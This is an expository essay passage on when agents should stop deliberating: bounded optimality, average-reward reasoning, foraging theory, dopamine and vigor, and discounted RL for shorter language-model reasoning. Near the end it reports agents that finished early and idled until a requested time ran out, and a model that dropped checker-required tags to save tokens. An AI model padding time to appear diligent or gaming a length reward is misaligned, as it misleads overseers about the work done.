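| Discount rate per second | Careful method | Quick method |
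|---|---|---|
| 0% | no best time; value approaches 1 | no best time; value approaches 0.6 |
| 1% | stop after 27 seconds; value 0.56 | stop after 9.5 seconds; value 0.49 |
| 10% | stop after 6.2 seconds; value 0.21 | stop after 2.7 seconds; value 0.33 |

The computer should use the careful method at 1% per second and the quick one at 10%. So if the patient suddenly gets worse, the computer should change its method as well as stop sooner. Horvitz suggests that under still greater pressure, a stored default answer may be better than anything the computer could work out in time.

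All this requires a program that has a usable answer when it is interrupted. Otherwise it can't trade quality for speed, because stopping early leaves it without an answer. Horvitz complains that the theory of algorithms usually treats an answer as either complete or worthless. An anytime algorithm instead produces a usable answer early and improves it as it runs. Many chess programs do this by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and playing the best move they have found when time runs out.

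### Deciding when to stop takes time too

An agent that works out the best moment to stop thinking spends time on that too. It could then ask how long to spend on this second question, and so on without end. Horvitz concedes in a footnote that someone has to cut the regress short with a rough limit. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that choosing the best computations is often harder than the problem they are meant to solve. Good had used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. Russell and Subramanian object that an agent which tried to do this perfectly for every decision might never reach a decision.

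One reply is that a stopping rule can require little computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes resource-rational analysis, a research programme that treats limits on time and computation as part of the agent's problem. Some of its rules are simple. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues treated an AI system's revision of its own answers as a stopping problem and obtained a threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. An agent with such a rule only has to compare its latest result with the threshold, as the job seeker compares a wage with her reservation value.

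More elaborate control can also be worth the effort. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave language-model agents an explicit procedure for deciding which work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three models, these agents did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. They also used more of their allowed computation, so the result shows that planning can improve quality, but not that it saves effort. In longer runs, according to the paper, the planning "becomes work in its own right".

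Russell and Subramanian answer the regress by changing what the designer optimises. Under bounded optimality, the designer looks for the program that will do best on a given machine in a given environment, and the program doesn't have to justify each of its own computations. In one of their examples, a machine can use three decision rules:

| Rule | Running time | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
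| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the machine has eight seconds, it should use rule C. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then use whatever answer it has. Rule C finishes in time only 30% of the time, for an average quality of 0.21. If the machine runs A and then B, it has an answer of quality 0.2 between seconds 2 and 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, for an average of 0.25. No other sequence does better. The designer can calculate this once, and the machine then runs the sequence without deliberating.

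The designer still has to do the calculation and decide when a program is good enough. But doing this once for all the decisions the program will ever make takes much less work than repeating the analysis each time.

A designer may not need to know the deadline. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. Suppose the true deadline is just under sixteen seconds. The best complete answer then comes from the eight-second program, which finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, all the programs up to and including the sixteen-second one would take 31/4, or about 8 seconds, and so finish before the deadline. Faster hardware can therefore make up for not knowing the deadline.

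A program that nobody interrupts needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian note that when each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the right stopping time depends on that amount. They therefore give the program an aspiration level, which is the quality of answer at which it should act. The designer has to calculate this level from the loss per second. If delay loses nothing and the answers keep improving, the designer has no such level to give the program.

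## An endless series of games: why time can have a price without running out

A job seeker who doesn't discount has no reason to settle for an offer, and a program that loses nothing by delay has no reason to stop computing. Each has only one task. If an agent has an endless series of tasks, finishing one lets it start the next, so delay reduces the number it finishes in a given period, even though its time will never run out.

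Suppose a woman plays the board game Go forever, starting a new game as soon as the last one ends. She gains one point for each win and loses one for each loss. If she plays slowly, a game takes an hour and she wins 70% of the time. If she plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and she wins 60% of the time.

A slow game earns her 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, and a fast one only 0.2. But she can play three fast games in an hour, so fast play earns 0.6 points an hour and slow play 0.4. Over an endless series both totals are infinite, but fast play has the higher average reward. After 1,000 hours of fast play, she can expect to have 200 more points than slow play would have earned her, and the expected gap keeps growing.

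So an agent can have a reason to hurry without a deadline, a discount factor or any risk of death. The player has unlimited hours, but an hour she spends on one game can't be spent on another. Her reason also depends on having unlimited games. If she had forever to play only 100 games, she should play slowly and earn 40 points instead of 20.

### The price of an hour

Suppose other players regularly offer her Go puzzles that take two hours to solve and earn her one point each. In two hours of fast play she would earn 1.2 points, so she should refuse. If she could only play slowly, she would give up 0.8 points and should accept. The opportunity cost of time is what an agent could have gained elsewhere in the time an activity takes. For the fast player, it is 0.6 points an hour.

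Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive the general rule. Suppose an agent's life consists of repeated rounds, in each of which it earns R points in T hours. In each round it can also take up an activity that earns r points and lasts t hours. If it does, its average changes from R/T to

(R + r)/(T + t).

This new average lies between R/T and r/t, so it is higher than the old one exactly when r/t is greater than R/T. The agent should therefore take up the activity only if it earns more per hour than everything else does on average.

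To choose between two activities, an agent should compare the extra reward with the extra time. A slow game earns the player 0.2 points more than a fast one but takes 40 minutes longer, so the player earns 0.3 points an hour for the extra time. That is less than the 0.6 points an hour the player can earn by starting another fast game.

If she has to wait an hour for an opponent after every game, she should play slowly instead. Fast play then earns 0.2 points every 80 minutes, or 0.15 an hour, and slow play earns 0.4 points every two hours, or 0.2 an hour. The two styles are equally good when the wait is 20 minutes. Someone who saw her switch from fast to slow play might think she had become more patient, although only the supply of opponents had changed.

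### When to leave a patch

Many activities yield less per minute the longer they last. A bird that lands on a bush finds the easy berries first, then has to search harder for the rest. It could fly to a fresh bush, but it finds no food on the way. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that such an animal should leave when its current rate of finding food falls to its average rate over the whole cycle of flying and feeding. Staying raises the average only while the current rate is above it. Biologists call this result the marginal value theorem.

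Suppose a bird finds 60t/(t + 10) berries in its first t minutes on a bush, and the next bush is ten minutes away.

| Minutes on each bush | Berries found | Current rate per minute | Average rate per minute, including the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 48 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The bird should leave after ten minutes, with half the berries still on the bush. If the bushes were 40 minutes apart, the best average would be only 0.67 berries a minute, and the bird should stay for 20 minutes. If they were two and a half minutes apart, it should leave after five.

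Unlike an agent that follows the waiting rule, the bird needs no discount rate, because the other bushes determine its threshold. Similarly, the owner of the improving button would have a best time to press if a new button appeared whenever she pressed the old one. She would earn 0.5 points per step by pressing each button at time 1, but only 0.375 by pressing each at time 2.

Even with a supply of new bottles, the owner of a wine that gains a point a day has no best date to drink it. If she starts ageing a new bottle as soon as she has drunk the last, she averages one point a day however long she keeps each one. If each new bottle takes a day to arrive, keeping a bottle for t days earns t/(t + 1) points a day, so keeping it longer is always better. The marginal value theorem gives no date in either case because the wine's growth never falls below its average.

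People also seem to give up sooner when their time is worth more. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports that people waited less for a reward when they had been earning money at a high rate. It gives the example of someone who waits 15 minutes for a bus, then takes a taxi that was available from the start. That can be sensible if the long wait suggests that the bus may still be a long way off.

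### How fast to act

An agent can also choose how quickly to act. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) model a rat in a cage with a lever that delivers food. The rat repeatedly chooses an action, such as pressing the lever, checking the food tray or grooming, and how many seconds to take doing it.

Acting quickly takes effort. In the model, an action that lasts τ seconds uses C/τ units of effort, so doing it in half the time doubles the effort. Acting slowly uses up time in which the rat could have earned its average reward of ρ per second, so it gives up ρτ. The combined loss is

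C/τ + ρτ,

which is smallest when τ = √(C/ρ). If C is 1, the rat should take two seconds over an action when the average reward is 0.25 per second, one second when it is 1, and half a second when it is 4.

The average reward depends on how fast the rat works, so the two have to be calculated together. In the simplest case, the rat only presses the lever, and each press earns a pellet worth r that takes no time to eat. The best time per press is then 2C/r. Hunger makes food more valuable, which Niv and colleagues illustrate with a threefold difference. If a pellet is worth 1 to a full rat and 3 to a hungry one, and C is 1, the full rat should take two seconds over each press and the hungry rat two thirds of a second. The hungry rat works faster but puts three times as much effort into each press.

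The reward for an action doesn't appear in √(C/ρ), so a hungry rat should hurry over everything, including grooming, to get back to the lever sooner. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry animals do even things unrelated to getting food faster, which had looked like a waste of energy.

They also propose that the brain represents the average reward by its background level of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. In earlier experiments, rats with depleted dopamine pressed levers less often, especially when each pellet required many presses. Niv and colleagues reproduced this pattern by lowering the average reward in their simulation by 60%, which makes each press take about 58% longer under the square-root formula. The total number of presses changed little when every press earned a pellet, because the simulated rats then spent most of the session eating.

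### What later experiments found

Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, tested the behavioural part of the model on 21 people in a laboratory and 90 online. They caught a fish each time they tapped a key. The price of fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds, and in one part of the game the same catch was worth eight times as much real money as in the other. Now and then the fishing rod broke, and the player had to tap another key five times to mend it, earning nothing while the clock kept running.

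In both groups, people tapped faster when fish were worth more. They also mended the rod faster in the more valuable part of the game, just as the model predicts that a rat will hurry its grooming. In the simplest version of the model, raising the stakes eightfold should reduce the delay between taps by well over half, but the regression estimates imply a reduction of about a tenth at most. People may already have been tapping close to their top speed, and eight times the money may not have felt eight times as valuable. Nair and colleagues allow for such differences by estimating each person's sensitivity to reward.

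The evidence about dopamine is less clear. According to the review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, Beierholm and colleagues found that people responded faster when their average reward was higher, and that this link was stronger in people who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, than in those on a placebo. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined placebo-controlled experiments on healthy volunteers and found that raising dopamine made people act more vigorously for rewards, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the analysis pools tasks that varied the size of each reward with tasks that varied the average reward, so it can't show that dopamine works by representing the average.

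*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports an experiment that provides evidence against the proposal. Healthy volunteers did two tasks in which they had to decide how much effort to make. The experiment found that dopamine affected their vigour without acting through the opportunity cost of time.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, under the formula √(C/ρ), an animal that thinks effort is four times as costly should slow down exactly as much as one that thinks its average reward is a quarter as large. Researchers have used both to explain the slow movements of people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson’s Disease Across Scales* describes research in which patients moved as if they underestimated the opportunity cost of time, and models in which effort seems greater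 to them.

The reward for the particular action matters too, although the simple formula leaves it out. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, people reached faster for a target when they expected a higher reward from it. Niv and colleagues had noted similar findings and suggested that brief bursts of dopamine might briefly raise the background level. So the experiments support the claim that people speed up when their time is worth more, but they don't settle whether dopamine signals the value of that time to the brain.

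### Why an efficient agent can look impatient

Psychologists often measure impatience by offering a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Sutlief and colleagues point out that the best choice depends on what happens between one offer and the next. In one of their examples, an animal can have 2.5 units of reward after 2.5 seconds or 5 units after 8.5 seconds. Suppose it then waits six seconds, without reward, for the next choice. The small reward brings in 2.5 units every 8.5 seconds, or 0.29 per second, and the large one 5 units every 14.5 seconds, or 0.34 per second. The animal should choose the large reward.

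Delay still reduces the value of the large reward. An animal that received about 2.07 units immediately, then waited six seconds for the next offer, would also average 0.34 per second. So 5 units after 8.5 seconds are worth only 2.07 units now. If the animal earns nothing between offers, the immediate value of a reward r that takes t seconds is

r/(1 + t/T),

where T is the time between offers. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with κ = 1/T. An agent that has no preference for earlier rewards, and only wants as much as possible per second, can therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter.

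Sutlief and colleagues divide this loss of value into two parts. One is the opportunity cost, the reward the animal would have earned elsewhere, which is zero here. The other, which they call the apportionment cost, arises because a longer delay takes up a larger share of each round, so the animal gets fewer rounds in the same time.

Their formula also explains why people and animals seem to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. Suppose an animal earns 0.1 units per second outside the activity and spends ten seconds outside it in each round. If a reward takes ten seconds, the formula subtracts the one unit the animal could have earned elsewhere, and the apportionment cost then halves what is left. A reward of 2 units is therefore worth as much as 0.5 units received immediately, or 25% of its size. A reward of 10 units is worth 4.5, or 45%, because the one unit subtracted is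 a smaller share of it.

People may discount delayed rewards less than animals do for a similar reason. Animals in experiments usually have to sit through the delay, whereas people often answer questions about delays during which they could do other things. These people give up no outside reward by choosing the later option, so they should discount less.

Animals and people do show real impatience, however. When they choose between two rewards, they often take the small one even though the large one would earn them more in the long run. But when an experimenter offers one reward at a time, to take or leave, they choose almost perfectly. A general dislike of waiting doesn't explain this difference, because it would impair both kinds of decision.

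Sutlief and colleagues suggest that the animals judge reward rates correctly but give too little weight to the time between offers. They call this the Malapportionment Hypothesis. In the example above, an animal that treats the six-second gap as three seconds estimates 0.45 per second for the small reward and 0.43 for the large one, so it chooses the small one. It can still decide correctly whether to take a single offer, because it only has to compare the rate of that reward with the rate outside.

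This fits the published pattern, but Sutlief and colleagues ran no new experiment. They looked for errors that would reproduce known results, and overestimating the time spent on the reward fits those results just as well as underestimating the time outside it. Their argument also applies only to choices that recur. Someone who prefers $20 now to $50 in three weeks, and will get only one such offer, can't say that taking the $20 frees her for the next offer.

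### Lessons without end

Average reward gives the Go player a reason to play fast but not to start soon. She could sit idle for a million years, then play fast forever, and her long-run average would still be 0.6 points an hour, just as Hutter's agent could waste its first million days.

Average reward also makes her too willing to invest. Suppose a professional offers her lessons. Each lesson takes her away from the coffee shop for a week, deducts 50 points, and turns 1% of her remaining losses into wins. If she plays fast, day and night, the first lesson raises her average from 0.6 to 0.624 points an hour. She gives up about 151 points, counting the games she misses, and earns them back in 37 weeks. With each further lesson, earning back the points takes slightly longer.

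| Lessons already taken | Time for one more lesson to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 weeks |
| 100 | 5 years |
| 500 | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 61,000 years |

A player who will live for ever always has time to earn back the loss, so another lesson is always worthwhile. If she follows that reasoning every week, she never plays again and loses 50 points a week for ever. Like the owner of the improving wine, she has a good reason for each delay but ends up worse off because she always delays.

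Discounting would give her a reason to stop taking lessons. At a rate of 5% a year, she should take about 210 lessons over four years and then play. A player who dislikes discounting needs another way to count finite losses.

### Gain and bias

One remedy keeps the average but adds a second test. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, define the gain, which is the long-run average reward, and the bias, or relative value, which is the sum of the differences between each period's reward and that average. A plan is gain-optimal if no other plan has a higher gain. It is bias-optimal if it also has the highest bias of all the gain-optimal plans.

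For the Go player without lessons, every plan that ends in endless fast play has a gain of 0.6. The bias shows what she wins or loses before settling into it:

| What she does before playing fast for ever | Bias in points |
|---|---|
| Solves a two-hour puzzle for 5 points, once | +3.8 |
| Nothing: she starts at once | 0 |
| Solves a two-hour puzzle for 1 point, once | −0.2 |
| Sits idle for an hour | −0.6 |
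| Sits idle for a million years | about −5.3 billion |

She should therefore start at once, unless someone offers her the 5-point puzzle. The bias subtracts 0.6 points for every hour she spends on something else, so the opportunity cost of time now applies to one-off activities as well as recurring ones. Ramsey's shortfall from bliss works the same way.

The second test also helps when only one lesson is available. Every gain-optimal plan includes that lesson, since it raises her average for ever, but putting it off for a week loses her about four points because she plays that week at the lower rate. If two teachers offer the same lesson for 50 and 80 points, her average reward is the same with either, but her bias is 30 points higher if she chooses the 50-point lesson. An agent that follows both tests therefore has reason to act soon and to avoid wasting resources.

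With an unlimited supply of lessons, the player still has no best plan. If she stops after some number of lessons, one more would raise her average. If she plays for a week before taking another lesson, she would do better to take the lesson first and play that week with more skill. The only plan that neither change can improve is to take lessons forever, which means she never plays. She could space her lessons ever further apart so that her average approached the maximum of three points an hour, but her total shortfall from that maximum would be infinite. The bias would be infinitely negative for every such plan, so it couldn't rank them.

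The second test also doesn't limit how much she should sacrifice for a higher average, because the bias only decides between plans with the same average. Suppose a course loses her a billion points and raises her average by a billionth of a point an hour. It would take more than 100 trillion years to make up the loss, but by this test she should still take the course. Arrow similarly objected that saving without discounting can require too much sacrifice.

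A player loses by playing slowly only because another game is waiting, so an agent with fewer opportunities may have less reason to hurry. If an agent can earn just one point in its endless life, every plan has a gain of zero. The bias is 1 if it ever earns the point and 0 if it never does, so the agent should make sure it earns the point but has no reason to earn it soon. Blackwell optimality, a stricter standard that requires a plan to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1, would favour earning the point as early as possible.

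## Mazes and language models: learning when only success is rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In a well-known textbook exercise, a designer wants a robot to learn to escape from a maze. The robot gets one point when it reaches the exit and nothing before then, and it tries to maximise its total reward without discounting. After much training, it is no better at escaping than at the start, and the student has to explain why.

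The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the robot could not get more reward by escaping faster. A robot that wanders at random through a finite maze with no traps will eventually find the exit and get one point, the same as a robot that takes the shortest route.

### Discounts, step costs and time limits

Suppose the maze has a safe route of 30 steps and a shortcut of 10 steps over a weak bridge. Half the time the bridge collapses, and the robot falls into a pit and gets nothing. Without discounting, the safe route is worth 1 point and the shortcut 0.5, so the robot should take the safe route. The designer can put the robot under time pressure in several ways.

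| Rule | Safe route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 1 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Each step loses 0.01 points | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Each step loses 0.03 points | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Limit of 20 steps | 0 | 0.5 |

If discounting starts with the second step, the safe route is worth γ²⁹ and the shortcut γ⁹/2. They are equal when γ²⁰ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.966. The shortcut saves 20 steps but halves the robot's chance of success, so it is better only if a 20-step delay cuts the reward's value by more than half.

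With a penalty of c per step, the safe route is worth 1 − 30c and the shortcut is worth 0.5 − 10c, so the robot should switch to the shortcut when c exceeds 0.025. Step penalties work well in a maze without traps. If the robot loses one point per step, its total is minus the number of steps, so the shortest route is best.

In a maze with traps, a penalty for each step can make failure the best option. Suppose there is also a pit two steps from the start. With a penalty of 0.07 per step, the safe route is worth −1.1, the shortcut −0.2 and the pit −0.14, so the robot should jump straight into the pit. Discounting never has this effect, because certain failure is worth zero and any chance of escape is worth more.

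Like any time budget, a limit on steps rules out slow routes but doesn't favour the fastest of those that remain. It still discourages random wandering, since a wandering robot may run out of steps.

### Success first, then speed

A designer may want the robot to hurry without taking risks to save time. Blackwell optimality, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, expresses this goal by requiring a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to be best for every γ close enough to 1. The 30-step route meets this requirement because it beats the shortcut whenever γ is above 0.966 and any slower safe route whenever γ is below 1.

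How close γ must be to 1 depends on the alternatives. If someone repairs the bridge so that it collapses only 1% of the time, the shortcut is worth 0.99γ⁹, and the safe route is better only when γ is above about 0.9995. A robot with γ = 0.99 should now cross the bridge. Many designers would be happy with that, but a Blackwell-optimal robot would still take the safe route, and would walk a million extra steps to avoid even the slightest risk of failure.

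If the robot has a finite number of policies and a maximum number of steps, at least one policy is Blackwell optimal. The difference in value between any two policies is then a polynomial in γ, which is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. The ranking of policies therefore stops changing once γ passes some point below 1. With infinitely many policies, there may be no such point. For example, Hutter's immortal agent has no Blackwell-optimal plan because the best cycle for taking action b keeps getting later as γ rises.

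### Showing the agent a clock

When the time limit is part of the task, an agent can do its best only if it can tell how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for one point. After jumping, it is trapped and loses a point on every remaining step. In a game of ten steps, it should jump on the tenth and finish with one point. If it jumps on the first, it finishes with −8. An agent that can't tell which step it is on does best never to jump.

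Another of their examples resembles the choice between the two routes. A driver is stuck in a queue of cars, nine places from an exit worth one point. On each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the game.

With unlimited time and no discounting, the driver should never overtake. She is certain to arrive if she stays in the queue, and takes 18 steps on average. If she always overtakes, she arrives only about 35% of the time, in about ten steps.

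With a time limit, the best choice changes from step to step. If she has nine places to go and nine steps left, she has to move forward on every step. Her chance of doing so is 0.2% if she stays in the queue and 13% if she overtakes. If she is one place from the exit with one step left, she should also overtake. But with two steps left, she should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it doesn't move. This gets her to the exit 90% of the time, compared with 88% if she is ready to overtake on both steps.

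A constant discount factor can't produce this behaviour. However long the driver has been driving, she always stays in the queue if γ is above about 0.857 and always overtakes if it is below. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the task, those given the remaining time learned to adjust their risks to it. The others settled on various fixed mixtures of staying and overtaking, depending on the random seed.

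Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as it could in a fixed time. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to dive forward at the last moment, when falling over no longer mattered.

That dive would be a mistake if the robot were meant to keep hopping. Designers often train agents in short runs even when the real task has no end, because restarting gives the agent more varied experience. They commonly make the error of treating the end of a run as the end of the task, so the agent learns as if nothing came afterwards. Pardo and colleagues correct this by adding the agent's own estimate of the rewards it would have earned had the run continued. With this correction, a robot trained only in runs of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps.

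### Language models that earn a point for the right answer

Developers train many language models much like the maze robot. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer. In one common training method, an automatic checker awards one point if the final answer is correct and nothing if not. Each token is like a step in the maze, and a correct answer is like the exit.

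Under this reward a model gains nothing by being brief, and training can make its answers longer, partly because extra working sometimes helps. If checking a calculation raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 90.1%, checking increases the expected reward, even if it takes a thousand tokens. The reward also doesn't discourage tokens that don't help, so a habit such as restating the question can survive.

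The learning method can also encourage longer answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. The original version of GRPO averages each answer's effect over its length. If a wrong answer gets a total penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token in a long wrong answer less than each token in a short one. Among correct answers, the averaging favours short ones, so it encourages length most on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

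Discounting gives the model a direct reason to be brief. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that answers correctly with probability p and whose correct answers have an average length of L tokens. A correct answer of n tokens is worth γⁿ⁻¹. When γ is very close to 1, this is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(n − 1), for the same reason that simple interest is close to compound interest over a short period. Averaging over the correct answers and multiplying by p gives the model's approximate value:

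p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Suppose γ is 0.9999 and a model answers 90% of questions correctly, using 201 tokens on average. Its value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.882. Cutting its correct answers to 151 tokens without losing accuracy would raise its value to about 0.887. The value would still rise if the cut reduced accuracy by slightly less than half a percentage point. At γ = 0.99999, the same cut would make up for an accuracy loss of only about a twentieth of a percentage point.

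So as γ approaches 1, length matters only when choosing between equally accurate models. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal model has the highest accuracy available and, among the models with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. The proof that such a model exists requires a finite number of policies. Training can adjust a model's probabilities in infinitely many ways, but if the model always writes the most probable next token, up to a maximum length, it has only finitely many possible policies.

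Ayoub and colleagues correctly conclude that, up to a point, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length, but a little shortening may be enough to reach that point. The theorem shows that a model can drop tokens that don't contribute to its accuracy. If nearly all of its tokens help a little, its best answers will still be long.

The theory also gives little practical help in choosing γ. Ayoub and colleagues derive a value guaranteed to be close enough to 1, but it approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of possible situations grows, and for a language model every possible string of tokens is a separate situation. They therefore chose γ by experiment.

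### What happened to the answers

Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO to train four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4) on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. For each model, they looked for the γ that gave the shortest answers while keeping accuracy during training at least as high as without discounting.

They discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of tokens in the working. They did not discount a separate reward for laying out the answer properly. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes saved tokens by leaving out tags that the checker needed or by dropping zeros from large numbers.

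Discounting can also make a model stop so early that it loses the ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from a copy of itself that they kept updating during training. Because shorter answers provide less material to learn from, they also let the models trained with discounting write more answers where a fair comparison required it.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
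|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

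On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, answers became 13% to 22% shorter and accuracy hardly changed. Phi-4's answers became a third to two fifths shorter. Its large gains in accuracy on two math competitions amount to only four of the 40 problems on AMC and fewer than two of the 30 on AIME. Qwen2.5 14B showed a similar pattern on the same four tests, with answers 14% to 22% shorter.

Ayoub and colleagues chose γ to preserve accuracy in training, so their results show that a suitable γ existed, not that every discount is harmless. They also varied γ on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy, just as a robot with too low a γ takes the weak bridge.

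### Charging for tokens or limiting them

Developers can also subtract a small penalty for each token from the reward. Ayoub and colleagues count Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette's work among such methods and argue that a small enough penalty also puts accuracy first and length second.

With larger penalties, the two approaches can differ, as they do for the robot near the pit. Suppose a model can either write 1,000 tokens for a 10% chance of solving a hard problem or give a wrong answer in 5 tokens. With a flat penalty of 0.001 per token, trying is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and giving up is worth −0.005, so the model should give up. With γ = 0.999, trying is worth about 0.04 and giving up is worth nothing, so it should try. Penalizing only correct answers would remove this difference, as long as the penalty never exceeded the reward for being right.

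A token limit works like the limit in the maze. An answer that exceeds it earns nothing, and a model has no reason to finish well inside it. However, a limit is easier to change than γ or a penalty, which a developer has to choose before training. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck's L1 method trains a model to follow a length that the user states in the prompt. The user can then ask for a long answer to one question and a short answer to the next, but has to judge how much working each question needs.

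### Do models notice a time limit?

Tokens are an imperfect measure of time once a model uses tools, because a single command may take an hour to run. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models limits in seconds and a timer they could check. Qwen3-8B finished only 30% of its answers on time when given three quarters of the time it normally took on AIME problems. Longer limits barely changed how much it wrote.

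Ma and colleagues then trained the model on about a million examples of timed reasoning, after which it finished 47% of the AIME answers on time. Reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on timing raised the figure to 53%. When they rewarded only correctness at this stage, the figure was 33%, hardly better than at the start.

Their reward encouraged the model to use all the time it had. A late answer earned nothing, but a correct answer on time earned a bonus that grew with the share of the time used. The model got 71% of the bonus for finishing at the halfway point and all of it for finishing exactly at the limit. The trained model wrote more when it had more time, and its accuracy under the short limit rose from 27% to 33% on AIME and from 42% to 52% on MATH. Such a reward makes sense if extra working improves the answer in ways the checker can't detect, but otherwise it encourages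 the model to waste time.

Knowing the deadline is also less useful than knowing how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate the terms of a job. The agents had four to six minutes on a simulated clock that advanced as if they were speaking at 150 words a minute. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 97 when each message also showed the time remaining.

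The offers were about equally good in both cases, but agents that could see the remaining time were much more willing to accept them. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, the agents reached a deal at least 98% of the time. This suggests they could bargain well and count turns but couldn't keep track of time, much like Pardo's driver without a clock. However, Sehgal and colleagues found that the effect varied between models, and that words conveying urgency could work better than an exact countdown.

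### Filling an hour

More recent models keep time much better, though not all of them do. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three AI agents 222 tasks, including programming, web research and reproducing scientific results. Each instruction ended with a request to work for a full period, from a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time, and each did every task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

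| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | How much longer it worked when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It usually ran over the shortest requested periods and stopped less than a third of the way through the longest. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where it could always find something else to improve.

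An agent that finishes on time may not have spent all of that time making progress. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko checked what Astra was doing near the end of 49 tool-use tasks in which it stopped on time. In 11 it was still making progress, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and told the computer to sleep until the time was up. On one multiple-choice question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock.

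Working longer usually didn't improve the score. Each agent scored the same with the longest period as with the shortest on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher on only about a quarter. On one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. But on most tasks, an agent lost nothing by stopping early. A request to work for a full hour therefore conflicts with working efficiently unless the agent can use the extra time to improve its result.

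### Stopping too soon

On longer and harder tasks, stopping early does reduce quality. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent chose to stop early, typically after using about a third of its time. A second collection covered software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and 77% of those runs ended early.

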